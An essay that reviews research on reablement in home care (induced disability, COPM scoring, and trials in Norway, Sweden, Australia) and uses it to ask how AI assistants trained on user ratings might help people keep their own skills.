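# Reablement in home care as a guide for AI assistants that preserve their users' abilities

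## The basic ideas of reablement and of training AI assistants

Reablement is a form of home care, mostly for older people, in which care workers spend a few weeks helping someone return to doing everyday tasks themselves. In ordinary home care, the worker more often does the tasks for them. People who build AI assistants face a similar choice between having the assistant do a job for its user and having it help the user do the job.

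Suppose an 82-year-old man has been home for three days after two weeks in hospital with pneumonia. He is weak and his fingers are stiff. A care worker arrives at eight o'clock, picks out a shirt and trousers, sits him on the edge of the bed and dresses him. She is kind and quick. By 8:15 he is in his chair and she is on her way to the next client.

If a reablement worker comes that morning instead, she sets the clothes out on the bed in the order he will need them, and then mostly waits. He finds the second sleeve on the third try and gets the trousers up with one hand on the bed frame. He can't manage the buttons, so she does them. Dressing takes over half an hour, and he is tired by the end.

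He ends up dressed either way. The first worker gave him doing-for help, where the helper carries out the task. The second gave him doing-with help, where he did as much as he could and she did the rest. The second visit also costs more. Rostgaard, Tuntland and Parsons (2023), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on reablement in several countries, point out that doing a task for someone usually costs less than making time for the person to do it.

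Care professionals use the term "activities of daily living" (ADL) for the everyday tasks a person needs to do to live at home. Basic activities include washing, dressing and eating. Instrumental activities, such as shopping, cooking and managing medicines, take more planning, and people can often cope for a while with someone else doing them.

### What counts as reablement

The closest thing to an agreed definition of reablement comes from a Delphi study by Metzelthin, Rostgaard and colleagues (2020), *Development of an internationally accepted definition of reablement*. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers a survey, sees the group's answers, and then answers again. Eighty-two experts from 11 countries took part over four rounds. In the last round, 62 of the remaining 79 experts (79 per cent) accepted the definition.

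The panel defined reablement as a person-centred approach that aims to improve a person's functioning, maintain or increase their independence in the daily activities that matter to them, and reduce their need for long-term services. The rest of the definition describes how a service does this, which the example of the man with the buttons can illustrate.

Reablement starts with a thorough assessment, in which somebody, often an occupational therapist, finds out what the person can do now and where exactly they get stuck. The support plan should then follow from the person's goals. They may not care at all about cooking but care a great deal about getting downstairs to see a neighbour. A coordinated team with different kinds of training carries out the plan. Without coordination, one worker might do up the buttons that the person managed alone the day before. The team visits repeatedly because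 the person needs practice, reassesses them at intervals, and changes the plan as they change. Equipment such as a grab rail, alterations to the home, and help from family and friends are also part of reablement.

A person can be independent without doing everything alone. Metzelthin and colleagues give the example of someone who washes their own face and brushes their own teeth but still needs company for a walk.

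The agreement was a little less clear than the 79 per cent suggests. Of the 17 experts who voted no, 11 thought the wording focused too much on physical functioning. The researchers widened it to "physical and/or other functioning" after the vote, so the panel never voted on the published wording. The experts also failed to agree that reablement has to be time-limited, and fewer than half of the British experts accepted the definition, perhaps partly for that reason. In practice, most services do have an end date. Metzelthin and colleagues put the usual length at 6 to 12 weeks, and Rostgaard and colleagues at 4 to 6. The end date seems important because a worker who knows when the visits will stop has a reason to think about how the person will manage afterwards.

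(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled and should begin "The end date is worth keeping in view".)

Reablement is closely related to rehabilitation. Metzelthin and colleagues distinguish the two by setting and occasion. Rehabilitation often follows an acute event and takes place under medical direction in a hospital or clinic, while reablement takes place at home and more often follows a gradual decline. Rostgaard and colleagues instead treat reablement as one form of rehabilitation. The man with pneumonia shows why the two are hard to separate, since he had an acute event but is now at home.

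Ordinary home care is easier to distinguish from reablement. A professional typically assesses the person's needs once, and workers then come at fixed times to do fixed tasks, often for years. In trials, researchers call whatever home care the control group receives "usual care". This may itself include therapy, so a trial can compare reablement with a smaller amount of similar help.

Reviewers still use these terms loosely. In *Rehabilitation, reablement, and restorative care approaches in the aged care sector*, Gough, Damarell and colleagues (2025) examined 41 systematic reviews and found that only 14 defined the approach they covered. Three of those gave a single definition for two different approaches.

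Some of the confusion about reablement comes from its history. *Reablement through time and space* (Clotworthy, Kusumastuti and Westendorp, 2021) traces the word to a 1947 editorial in the journal *Physiotherapy*, whose writer wanted it to replace "rehabilitation" and probably had injured soldiers in mind. The modern service owes more to the United States, where Mary Tinetti and colleagues published an evaluation of "restorative care" in 2002. They had retrained nurses, therapists and home health aides to work as one team towards goals agreed with the patient. British services took up the idea under the name reablement during the 2000s. Sweden had a local programme by the late 1990s, and Denmark and Norway followed about a decade later. Governments' hope of saving money on long-term care drove much of the expansion. *Defining Reablement in the Dutch Context* (Buma, Mouchaers and colleagues,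 2025) counts more than 15 countries that have embraced reablement, some as national policy and others only as a promising idea. Access remains uneven, and the OECD's *Promoting healthy ageing from the outset* describes reablement as still in its infancy.

### Scoring what matters to the person

A standard checklist will miss some goals if every client has different ones, so many reablement teams use the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure, or COPM. ("Occupation" here means anything a person does with their day, paid or not.) In an interview, the person names activities that matter to them and that they find difficult, rates how important each one is, and chooses up to five. They then rate how well they do each chosen activity and how satisfied they are with that, both from 1 to 10. The interviewer averages the performance and satisfaction ratings separately to give two scores.

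Suppose the man picks three activities, and the team interviews him again ten weeks later. His performance ratings might look like this:

| Activity | At the start | Ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Showering | 3 | 6 |
| Climbing the stairs | 4 | 5 |
| Making lunch | 5 | 7 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 6.0 |

His score has risen by 2.0 points. The importance ratings help to choose the activities, but the average counts each activity equally, so if he cared mainly about the stairs, a gain of 2.0 makes the result look better than it was.

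According to the COPM manual, a change of 2.0 points is clinically important, and researchers often use this threshold, as in the protocol for a Norwegian trial, *Reablement in community-dwelling adults*. But Ohno, Tomori and colleagues (2021), in *Examining minimal important change of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*, could not establish how the manual's figure was derived. They made their own estimate with 97 patients in rehabilitation wards in Tokyo, who gave COPM ratings about a month apart and also said whether each activity had improved.

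The answer depended on the method. The average gain in performance on activities that patients called "a little improved" was 2.62 points. The cut-off that best separated improved patients from unchanged ones was 1.75. Ohno and colleagues preferred a third estimate, 2.20, which corrects for the bias that can arise in the other two when most of the group has improved, as 80 of the 97 had. The man's gain of 2.0 is above the 1.75 cut-off and below the other two estimates, but it is within the margin of error around 2.20 (1.80 to 2.59).

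In the same data, 17 patients gave answers that put them in the "no change" group, yet their most common change in performance score was a gain of two points. This casts some doubt on the two-point rule. Seventeen is very few people, but I would still not rely heavily on a two-point gain in any one person.

The best cut-off also depends on who counts as improved. In a Danish study of 88 clients, *The responsiveness and minimal important change*, it changed according to whether the researchers counted every positive answer or only the two most positive ones. A person's standards can also change. After ten weeks of practice, the man may have a stricter idea of what showering well means and give himself a 5 for something he would once have rated a 7. Ohno and colleagues tried to limit this by showing patients a detailed description of each activity, written at the first interview, before they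 rated it again. The COPM is still useful despite these problems. In *Systematic review of measurement properties of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*, de Waal, Haaksma and colleagues (2022) found that it gives consistent results on repeat testing in older people's rehabilitation, with moderate agreement between interviewers and a moderate ability to detect change.

### How an assistant learns from ratings

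An AI chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. This alone does not make it helpful, so developers commonly show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer by estimating how much people would like it.

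In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent.

The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times, and the score it increases is called the reward. Developers also use other sources of reward, such as a second AI model that judges answers against written principles, or an automatic test of whether code runs. These too usually score finished work.

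Suppose a bookkeeper asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up overdue invoices. One assistant gives her the formula. Another asks what she has tried, explains the one function she was missing, and lets her finish the formula herself. Both formulas work. If asked to rate the assistants immediately, she might well give the first five stars and the second four, because the second took ten minutes and she had invoices to send.

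A month later she has to change the formula with no assistant to hand. Perhaps the second conversation left her able to do it. Perhaps the first did too, if she read the formula before pasting it in. The rating cannot settle this, because she gave it a month too early. If two assistants earn the same ratings and leave their users with very different abilities, training on those ratings has no way to favour the better one. And if people tend to rate the quick answer higher, training will drift towards doing-for help without any developer having chosen it. (This follows from how the training works. Whether AI help does weaken people's skills is a separate question, and needs evidence from people using it.)

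A developer could ask raters to consider what the user will learn. That would help somewhat, but the reward would then include a rater's guess about what the user will be able to do next month, and the rater is often a paid contractor who never needed the formula. To learn more, someone has to go back to the bookkeeper and find out both her aided performance, meaning how well she does the task with the assistant open, and her unaided performance, meaning how well she does it without the assistant.

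Reablement teams already go back to their clients, at least for as long as the service lasts. They have also had to work out which abilities a client wants to keep, how much to help on a given morning, and when to stop coming. The question is how far that experience can guide someone who designs, trains or judges an AI assistant meant to preserve its users' abilities. Trials of reablement have had mixed results, and they tested care workers in people's homes, so their findings apply to software only by analogy. The bookkeeper may also not want to learn the formula, and she may be right not to.

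(Correction: in the paragraph on the 17 "no change" patients, the last sentence should end "but the result is a reason not to lean hard on a two-point gain in any one person".)

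## How being helped can reduce what a person can do

The argument for reablement depends on the claim that people become less able to do a task when others keep doing it for them. Researchers state this claim with varying confidence. In the summary of their *Process evaluation of a reablement training program for homecare staff* (2021), Rooijackers, Zijlstra and colleagues write that home care staff often take over activities, "thereby undermining older adults' self-care skills". In the body of the paper, they write only that taking over "may" undermine these skills, which fits the evidence better.

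"Less able" can mean that a person has stopped doing a task they can still do, or that they have lost the ability to do it. Suppose the man recovering from pneumonia lets a care worker dress him every day for two months, and then one morning she doesn't come. He may dress himself, or he may try and find that he can't. The two months look the same in either case, and much of the research on care records only what people do.

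The help could have affected him in at least four ways. His body may have weakened, since dressing and walking to the wardrobe were much of the exercise he got. He may be out of practice at the steps, such as choosing which sleeve to start with when one shoulder is stiff. After two months of being dressed, he may have decided that he can't dress himself. Or the care worker may have unintentionally taught him to wait for help. If she chats while she dresses him and goes off to make the bed when he manages alone, waiting gets him company. Psychologists call this reinforcement, where a consequence makes the behaviour before it more likely.

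### What disuse does to the body

Researchers can study disuse directly by asking healthy people to stay in bed. In *Functional impact of 10 days of bed rest in healthy older adults* (2008), Kortebein and colleagues found that a small group of volunteers lost about 13 per cent of the strength in the muscles that straighten the knee after ten days. People need these muscles to stand up and climb stairs. The volunteers weren't ill, and ten days of ageing can't explain such a loss, so inactivity is the obvious cause.

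But ten days in bed involves far more inactivity than having someone else do your buttons. The care worker who dresses the man takes away perhaps half an hour of light effort. That is probably trivial for someone who then walks to the shops. It may matter for someone who spends the rest of the day in a chair, but a bed-rest experiment can't show how much.

Hospital patients get an amount of bed rest closer to that in the experiments. *Hazards of Hospitalization of the Elderly* cites a study of 60 people aged 75 or over who had been independent at home before an acute illness. Three quarters were no longer independent when they left hospital. The illness itself often doesn't explain the decline, since pneumonia may clear up in a few days and the patient may still never regain their earlier abilities. Time in bed is only one possible cause. In *Acute hospital care of the elderly*, Palmer writes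 that between 25 and 60 per cent of older patients are at risk of losing some physical independence, and names frailty, the severity of the disease and cognitive impairment as causes alongside the hospital environment.

### The puzzle experiment

Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer tested the effect of help itself in *Induced disability in nursing home patients* (1982). They randomly assigned 72 residents to three groups and measured how well each resident could do a simple jigsaw puzzle before and after a series of sessions. During the sessions, an experimenter actively helped residents in one group with the puzzle and only encouraged those in another. The experimenters left the third group alone.

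By the end, the residents who were only encouraged had improved at the puzzle, while those who were helped had become worse at it.

This result is valuable because residents were randomly assigned to get help or not. In ordinary care, the people who get the most help are usually the ones who were already struggling. Here, the helped residents should have been no frailer than the others, apart from chance differences. Muscle loss can't explain the result either, because muscles don't waste away over a few jigsaw sessions.

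Lost practice is a possible but incomplete explanation. Residents who get less practice because an experimenter places half the pieces should improve less, but it is harder to see why they would get worse. Getting worse looks more like the behaviour of people who had come to doubt themselves, or who were waiting for the experimenter to join in. The study's design can't separate these two explanations.

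The trial has other limits. Encouragement may itself do good, so comparing helped residents with encouraged ones doesn't isolate the effect of help. The group left alone got neither, which makes it a better comparison for measuring harm, but with 72 people split into three groups, a modest difference could easily be due to chance. The experimenters also helped residents whether or not they were stuck, because the random assignment required it. A sensible care worker wouldn't do that, though a hurried one might. The task was also a jigsaw, which was new and unimportant to the residents. The man with pneumonia has been putting on shirts for nearly eighty years, and a few weeks of help may weaken such an old skill much less. The trial shows that help can make performance worse over a short period, but not how often this happens with washing and dressing or how long it lasts.

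### What carers respond to

Margaret Baltes, Hans-Werner Wahl and their colleagues studied real care in nursing homes. Observers recorded what residents and staff did, in sequence. They coded a resident's self-care as dependent (asking for or accepting help with a sleeve) or independent (putting an arm into the sleeve), then coded what the other person did next. Staff could support dependence by taking over, support independence by encouraging the resident to carry on, or not respond. With enough of these pairs, the researchers could work out which responses tended to follow which acts.

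Staff usually helped straight away when older people acted dependently. When they acted independently, staff mostly did not respond, and sometimes took over anyway. Baltes and Wahl called these patterns "dependency-support scripts" and reported in 1992 that similar ones occurred when older people received care in their own homes.

Dannefer, Kelley and Okunade (2026), in *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, read this work as strong evidence that staff can create a need for help where none existed. The observations alone don support so strong a conclusion. Good carers also respond quickly when someone can't manage, so prompt help after a dependent act doesn't distinguish good care from bad. The silence after independent acts is more suspicious, because need doesn't explain it, but it still shows only what staff did after residents acted. Testing whether residents would act differently if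 staff did requires changing how staff respond.

In *Maintenance and rehabilitation of independence in old age* (1994), Baltes, Neumann and Zank trained nursing home staff to notice and support independent behaviour. Afterwards, staff did this more often and residents did more of their own self-care. This is the best evidence that carers' responses influence how much residents do. It is weaker evidence about ability, since the residents may have been able to do these things all along. Later work doesn't always measure the effect on the people receiving care. In *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* (2025), Hanniffy and Kelly trained three care assistants to prompt people with dementia before stepping in. All three improved, but the study measured their prompting, not what the people in their care could do.

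Staff may not notice that they respond this way. In a survey of 368 Dutch nursing staff, reported in *Do nursing staff encourage functional activity among nursing home residents?* (Kuk, den Ouden and colleagues, 2017), 72 per cent said their ward always or almost always encouraged residents to do activities of daily living independently. Only 11 per cent said the same about folding or putting away clothes. These figures are self-reported, and Kuk and colleagues note that other research finds residents largely inactive. In the literature covered by *What do we know about nursing practice*, a scoping review (a survey of what research exists on a subject), nurses appear to take over older people's self-care tasks regardless of how well those people function.

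Staff sometimes do a task for a resident even though they know she can do it herself. Dannefer and colleagues retell how a researcher, who was also a nurse practitioner, was spoon-feeding a resident called Emily and began to wonder whether Emily needed the help. She put her hand round Emily's, guided the spoon a few times, then moved the pudding in front of her. Emily ate the whole dish by herself. When the researcher told the staff, they replied, "yes, we know, but we don't have time."

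### Excess disability

Emily was more disabled in daily life than her condition alone made her, which care researchers call "excess disability." Hanniffy and Kelly trace it to other people's low expectations, which leave a person few chances to do what they can. Researchers measure it by comparing a person's capacity (what they can do in a standard or well-arranged setting) with their performance (what they do in ordinary life).

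*Disparity between capacity and performance in the International Classification of Functioning* (Ruiz-Garrós, Laborda Soriano and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for 129 people aged 50 and over in Spain. In domestic life, which includes cooking and housework, 40.5 per cent did less than they were capable of. Six people had no difficulty with domestic tasks under assessment but severe or complete difficulty at home. In self-care, 29 per cent did less than they were capable of, while in communication only two people did.

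Differences in which tasks a helper can take over do not fully explain this. A daughter can cook for her father but can't easily talk for him, yet 17 per cent also fell short in mobility, and nobody else can walk for them. Ruiz-Garrós and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the environment. Someone who is afraid of falling, or whose kitchen shelves are too high, will have a gap even without a helper.

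Nakanishi, Yamaga and Ikeya (2022) found a similar split among 35 people with mild dementia in Japan. In *Gaps between Activities of Daily Living Performance and Capacity*, an occupational therapist and a care worker who knew them rated what each person did in daily life, and then what the person could do at a day centre with suitable equipment and support. Higher scores meant less independence. For instrumental tasks such as shopping and cooking, the median score was 31.9 in daily life and 25.3 at the centre. For basic tasks such as eating and dressing, it was 4.5 in both. The study excluded people who lived alone, so every participant lived with someone who could take over the cooking.

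The day-centre score for "capacity" partly measures aided performance, because the therapists set up the room and gave whatever support they thought appropriate. A person might do well there and still be unable to make lunch alone in their own kitchen. The gap is a reason to think that better-arranged help would let people do more, but it doesn't establish how they would manage with no help.

If people start doing more for themselves soon after their care changes, they probably had the ability already. In five Pittsburgh nursing homes, researchers observed 84 residents with dementia, whose average score on a 30-point cognitive test was about 6, during five days of ordinary morning care. Over the next five days, the researchers looked for the dressing skills each resident still had and adapted the care to encourage residents to use them. Residents spent more of the morning taking part in dressing,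 and disruptive behaviour fell. The improvement lasted through three more weeks of the same approach.

People with dementia that severe don't relearn how to dress in five days. The researchers concluded that they had mostly removed a disability that the pattern of care had produced. The study had no separate control group, so some of the change may have come from the extra attention. But if the conclusion is right, the help had kept residents from using their skills, and at least some of those skills had survived. The new approach also took considerably more time, as Emily's carers would have predicted.

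### Frailer people get more help

If older people who get more care decline faster, that is weak evidence that help causes decline. Care services give more help to frailer people, who decline faster anyway, so over a year a group getting a lot of care would almost certainly decline faster than a group getting a little, whether the help was harmful, useless, or even slowing the decline. Epidemiologists call this confounding, which means that something else, here frailty, affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

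Adjusting for diagnosis wouldn't account for differences in disability. People with the same diagnosis can be in very different states, and staff respond to those differences. *Variations in levels of care between nursing home patients* found that disability was a better predictor than diagnosis of how much care patients received. Minutes of care are also a poor measure of how much staff do for patients rather than with them. When a patient is severely disabled, staff may spend less time on a task because they no longer wait for the patient to take part. A short visit can therefore mean either that the patient needs little help or that staff are doing everything.

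Frailty may account for much of the dependence that people blame on nursing homes. In *Disability in long-term care residents explained by prevalent geriatric syndromes*, Lane, Wodchis and colleagues (2017) concluded that residents' own conditions explained their disability, and not the characteristics of the homes. This should somewhat lower confidence in the claim that nursing homes make people dependent. But if staff in nearly every home take over dressing the residents, a comparison between homes won't detect the effect of doing so, however large it is.

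Dannefer and colleagues cite evidence pointing the other way. After one American facility let residents decide when to get up and make their own breakfast if they liked, deaths, infections and falls went down. That is encouraging, but we can't attribute all of the improvement to these changes, because the facility also let residents stay in the same room as their needs changed and gave them more control over who they ate with.

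Staff can also give too little help. The literature in the scoping review on nursing practice includes older people who had more difficulty, and needed more assistance, than their nurses realised. Someone like that may fall or give up on the task if staff withdraw help. The evidence on doing-for help does not imply that less help is always better.

The evidence for the four mechanisms varies considerably. Experiments show that disuse weakens people, though the experiments involved far more disuse than a visit to help someone dress. The staff-training study provides experimental evidence for reinforcement, at least as an influence on what people do. Lowered confidence fits the puzzle result, and Vern Bengtson's "cycle of induced incompetence", which Dannefer and colleagues describe, offers an explanation: people expect an older person to be incompetent and treat them that way, and the person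 comes to believe it. But the theory doesn't measure the effect's size. Lost practice is the hardest to isolate in this research, because in care it nearly always occurs alongside the others. Comparisons of whole reablement programmes with usual care can't separate the mechanisms either, since a programme changes all four at once.

### Which mechanisms could work through software

Having an AI assistant write a spreadsheet formula doesn't make a person physically weaker, so the mechanism with the firmest physical evidence doesn't apply. The other three could apply by analogy.

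Lost practice carries over most simply from home care to AI assistants. If the bookkeeper gets every formula from the assistant, she stops choosing functions and finding her own mistakes. She may also retain less skill than the man with the shirt, because he has decades of practice and she may have learned the function last spring.

Reinforcement would work a little differently. The chatbot gives her a formula within seconds when she asks for one, but produces nothing when she writes one herself, because she does that in a separate spreadsheet window. This resembles the pattern Baltes and Wahl observed, and it can arise without any developer intending it. She has an advantage over Emily because she decides when to ask for help, whereas Emily had a spoon coming towards her mouth. Tools that complete a line of code or a sentence before the person has finished typing are closer to Emily's case.

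It is harder to say how an assistant affects confidence. When a care worker dresses you, part of what she conveys is that she has looked at you and decided you can't do it yourself. An assistant gives the same formula to an expert and a beginner, so the bookkeeper has less reason to take it as a judgment of her ability. But every day she sees its quick, fluent answer next to her own slow attempt, and she could decide for herself that she can't do the work.

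Confounding is also a problem when studying AI assistants. If the people who use an assistant most are worse at spreadsheets without it, the assistant may have weakened their skills, or they may have used it because they were already bad at spreadsheets. And a bookkeeper who hasn't written a formula for six months may, like Emily, still be able to write one. A log of her requests can't show whether she can, because it records only what she asked for.

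## What trials of reablement found

If doing tasks for people wears down their abilities, people who get reablement should end up doing more for themselves than similar people who get ordinary home care. Researchers in several countries have tested this. The favourable studies mostly found modest gains, a Swedish trial found none, and reviewers who combine the results disagree about whether reablement improves daily function.

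The two largest studies here weren't randomised, so their results need more caution than their size suggests.

### Everyday activities

Tinetti's study, one of those two, compared 691 people who got restorative care from a Connecticut home care agency with 691 who got usual care, pairing each person with someone similar. The restorative group finished with slightly better scores for daily activities. But pairing only accounts for differences that the researchers recorded. If the restorative group happened to have more devoted families, its better scores could be due to the families' help rather than the care.

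The first randomised trial in Europe was much smaller. Tuntland, Aaslund and colleagues (2015), in *Reablement in community-dwelling older adults*, randomly assigned 61 people in a rural Norwegian municipality to reablement or usual care. Everyone first chose activities in a COPM interview. These activities became the goals of the reablement group's programme, which lasted ten weeks on average, but were used only to measure outcomes in the control group.

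Both groups began with average performance ratings below 3 out of 10. Three months later the reablement group averaged 6.9 and the control group 5.5. After adjustment for starting scores, the gap was 1.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.3 to 2.8. (A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well; if researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect.)

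The groups did not differ on grip strength or on a timed test of standing up and walking. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a difference, but people can also get better at dressing without getting stronger. The man with pneumonia might learn to sit down before putting on his trousers, or become more willing to try. Tuntland and colleagues suggest that confidence and changes to the task or the home may explain the result.

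Langeland, Tuntland and colleagues (2019), in *A multicenter investigation of reablement in Norway*, followed 707 people who received reablement and 121 who received standard care, across 47 municipalities. People's care depended on where they lived, because the comparison areas had not yet introduced reablement. The difference in COPM performance between the two groups was initially close to that in the small trial, then shrank. The table gives the differences in points, with confidence intervals.

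| Study | About 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuntland and colleagues (randomised) | 1.5 (0.3 to 2.8) | not measured | 1.4 (0.2 to 2.7) | not measured |
| Langeland and colleagues (not randomised) | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.10) | 1.42 (0.82 to 2.02) | not measured | 0.81 (−0.04 to 1.66) |

Reablement may speed up a recovery that people on standard care eventually make too, as Langeland and colleagues suggest. Alternatively, the effect may have lasted, but too few people remained in the study to show it. Data collection stopped on a fixed date, and at 12 months only 294 people in one group and 52 in the other gave COPM ratings.

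The reablement group also did better on a 12-point test of balance, walking and getting up from a chair, by 1.33 points at ten weeks and 1.03 at a year. People have to perform these tasks, so a more generous opinion of their own abilities won't raise their score.

But at the start, the reablement group was more motivated than the other group (8.2 against 7.4 out of 10) and rated its performance lower (3.46 against 4.00). People who start with unusually low scores tend to improve even without treatment. The researchers adjusted for starting scores, but the difference in motivation may be a sign of other differences that nobody measured.

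*A randomised controlled trial of the home independence program* (Lewin, de San Miguel and colleagues, 2013) randomly assigned 750 people in Western Australia to restorative or conventional home care. *An investigation of Reablement or restorative homecare interventions and outcome effects* (Bennett, Allen and colleagues, 2022), a review of eight randomised trials, reports that this trial's two groups barely differed in daily activities. The odds ratio was 1.02 at three months and 1.08 at twelve (interval 1.00 to 1.17), where 1 means no difference. The trial's striking result was about the care people received later.

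### The Swedish trial and its odd p-value

In *Interprofessional homebased reablement intervention for older adults in Sweden*, Gustafsson, Söderman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 237 people who had applied for home care to either intensive reablement or the municipality's ordinary care. The 120 people in the reablement group received support for up to three months from a team that could visit several times a day. The other 117 received ordinary care. Both groups improved on self-ratings and physical tests and kept their gains for at least three months afterwards. No difference between the groups was statistically significant.

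At the last measurement, mean COPM performance was 6.80 in the reablement group and 6.16 in the control group, yet the p-value was 0.60, which looks wrong at first. A p-value of 0.60 would mean that, if the two kinds of care work equally well, chance alone produces a gap at least this large 60% of the time.

That can't be right for a simple comparison of the two means. It would require a standard deviation (how widely scores spread around their average) of more than 9 points on a scale from 1 to 10. In the small Norwegian trial, the standard deviation was about 2.2. The figures would still be inconsistent even if half the Swedish participants had dropped out.

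The most likely explanation is that the p-value comes from a different comparison. Gustafsson and colleagues compared the groups using both follow-up measurements and adjusted for each person's starting score. The means they report appear to be unadjusted and from the last follow-up. These means probably overstate the benefit of reablement, because the controls who dropped out early had rated their performance higher at the start than the controls who stayed. Adjusting for starting scores would therefore narrow the gap between the groups.

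The p-value may also be a misprint, and readers can't check it because the article gives no standard deviations. The article does contain at least one error. The text describes a nearly significant difference in mobility as favouring the control group, but the table shows fewer problems in the reablement group. If the true p-value were 0.06, the COPM result would look much more like the Norwegian ones. The trial would still count as null, because the researchers tested 11 secondary outcomes and required a p-value below 0.004 to guard against flukes.

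A null result also doesn't prove that the two treatments are equal, although Gustafsson and colleagues call them "equivalent". They planned the trial around an effect of 0.46 standard deviations on a rating of life satisfaction, which came from a pilot study of 25 people. An effect half that size would be worth having, and this trial could easily have missed it.

### What happens when reviewers combine the trials

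Reviewers often combine trials that used different scales by converting each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

Cochrane's *Time-limited home-care reablement services (up to 12 weeks) for supporting older adults* (2016) found two eligible trials, the Australian one and the small Norwegian one. Its estimate for function at nine to twelve months was −0.30, with an interval of −0.53 to −0.06. Lower scores meant greater independence, so this estimate favours reablement. But it included only 249 of the trials' 811 participants, and the reviewers graded the evidence as very low certainty. They concluded that the evidence neither supported nor refuted reablement.

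*The components and effects of home rehabilitation on activities of daily living* (Högstedt, Grooten and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 randomised trials with 4,948 participants and grouped them by approach. Activity-based programmes, in which people practise chosen tasks and learn ways to work around their difficulties, improved basic activities by 0.29 standard deviations (0.17 to 0.41). Exercise programmes improved them by 0.43 (0.21 to 0.66), but the reviewers had much less confidence in that figure. Reablement showed no significant effect. The small Norwegian trial and the Swedish one gave a combined COPM performance result of 0.30 (−0.25 to 0.86).

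This 0.30 must be in standard deviations, although Högstedt and colleagues label it a mean difference, which would normally mean COPM points. The gaps in the two trials were 1.5 and 0.64 points, and an average can't be smaller than both of the numbers that go into it. Applying the usual formulas to the two trials' p-values, 0.02 and 0.60, reproduces the published estimate and interval to two decimal places.

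The estimated gain is about two thirds of a COPM point, with an interval from about half a point worse to nearly two points better. The result of "no significant effect" is therefore consistent with anything from slight harm to a gain that many clinicians would welcome.

It also means that the estimate depends heavily on the odd Swedish p-value. If that value were 0.06 instead of 0.60, the same formulas would give an estimate of about 0.37, with an interval that begins almost exactly at zero. Nobody has shown that 0.60 is a mistake, but whether reablement appears to work shouldn't depend so much on one decimal place in one table.

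The Cochrane review and the review by Högstedt and colleagues both estimate an effect of 0.30 in favour of reablement, but only one of their intervals excludes zero. The later review replaced the Australian trial with the Swedish one and kept the same 61 Norwegians, so it does not overturn the earlier review. The estimate for activity-based programmes is about the same size. It is more certain mainly because it draws on 1,048 people, while the COPM estimate for reablement draws on 291.

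Counting trials gives an equally divided picture. Twenty controlled studies published between 2002 and 2020 fit the Delphi panel's definition of reablement. Ten found a significant improvement in daily activities at the first follow-up, and ten did not. (A count like this gives a study of 61 people the same vote as one of 1,382, and a trial can miss significance simply by being small.)

Reablement seems most likely to bring a small average benefit to everyday function, though the margin of error is wide. The benefit may fade within a year.

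### Wellbeing, and what recipients say

A person could become more able without becoming happier. Reablement takes a lot of effort from people who may be tired or in pain, and some of them might have preferred to have a care worker dress them.

The trials show little sign of a lasting gain in wellbeing. In the Swedish trial, the groups finished at 70.0 and 67.5 out of 100 on life satisfaction, the main outcome (p = 0.53). Tuntland and colleagues found no significant difference on any of six quality-of-life questions, including ones on feelings and social activities. Cochrane's combined estimate slightly favoured reablement (−0.23), but its interval narrowly included zero (−0.48 to 0.02).

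The large Norwegian study had more positive results at first. After adjusting for starting scores, people in the reablement group rated their health about 6 points higher out of 100 than the comparison group at ten weeks, and nearly 8 points higher at six months. By a year the gap was under 3 points and no longer significant. The groups did not differ in anxiety, depression or pain at any of these points.

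Bennett and colleagues sound more confident, reporting significant improvements in quality of life in three trials. But their own table shows a significant improvement in only one, a New Zealand trial by Parsons and colleagues that tested a structured way of setting goals. The p-values for the other two are about 0.2, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

However, none of these trials found that reablement made people significantly less happy. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that their reablement group faced heavier demands than the control group but reported equally good health and quality of life. This is some evidence that expecting effort from people need not make them unhappy, but it comes from people who agreed to take part. In the large Norwegian study, low motivation was a main reason for declining.

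Wilde and Glendinning interviewed people who had used English reablement services, and some of their carers, for a 2012 paper called *If they're helping me then how can I be independent?* Many valued the service, but some hadn't understood what it was for. Some also wanted help with things that mattered more to them than washing and dressing, such as getting out of the house.

People who went through the Swedish programme said something similar about purpose. Gustafsson and colleagues describe goals, such as climbing stairs or showering without help, that could matter for reasons not measured by a function score. Managing the stairs, for example, could mean sharing an upstairs bedroom with a husband again. In interviews, participants also stressed their relationship with the team and said that support from relatives and neighbours helped them keep living at home. Some found it hard to put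 their goals into words.

In Australia, Mo, Scrivener and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary Allied Health Reablement Model of Care for Older People*, studied 50 people in nursing homes and the community before and after a reablement programme. Physical function improved slightly and quality of life stayed level, but some participants doubted that the gains would last without follow-up support. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the physical gain came from the programme. The participants' doubts are still worth taking seriously because the Norwegian results faded.

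### Later need for care

The results that most impressed governments were about how much care people later used. In Tinetti's study, 82 per cent of the restorative group were still at home when their episode of care ended, compared with 71 per cent of the usual-care group. Ten per cent of the restorative group had visited an emergency department, compared with 20 per cent of the usual-care group.

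The Australian trial produced the largest effect. At three months, the odds of still needing ongoing care were about a fifth as high in the restorative group as in the control group (odds ratio 0.18, confidence interval 0.13 to 0.26). At twelve months the ratio was still 0.22, and chance can't plausibly explain differences this large.

Bias might explain part of it. Raters for PEDro, a database of physiotherapy trials, gave the study by Lewin and colleagues 6 out of 10. They noted that the people enrolling participants could have known which group the next person would join, and that the assessors knew which care each person had received. Bennett and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias for similar reasons. They also thought the groups had differed at the start in a way that favoured the programme, although PEDro's raters considered the groups comparable.

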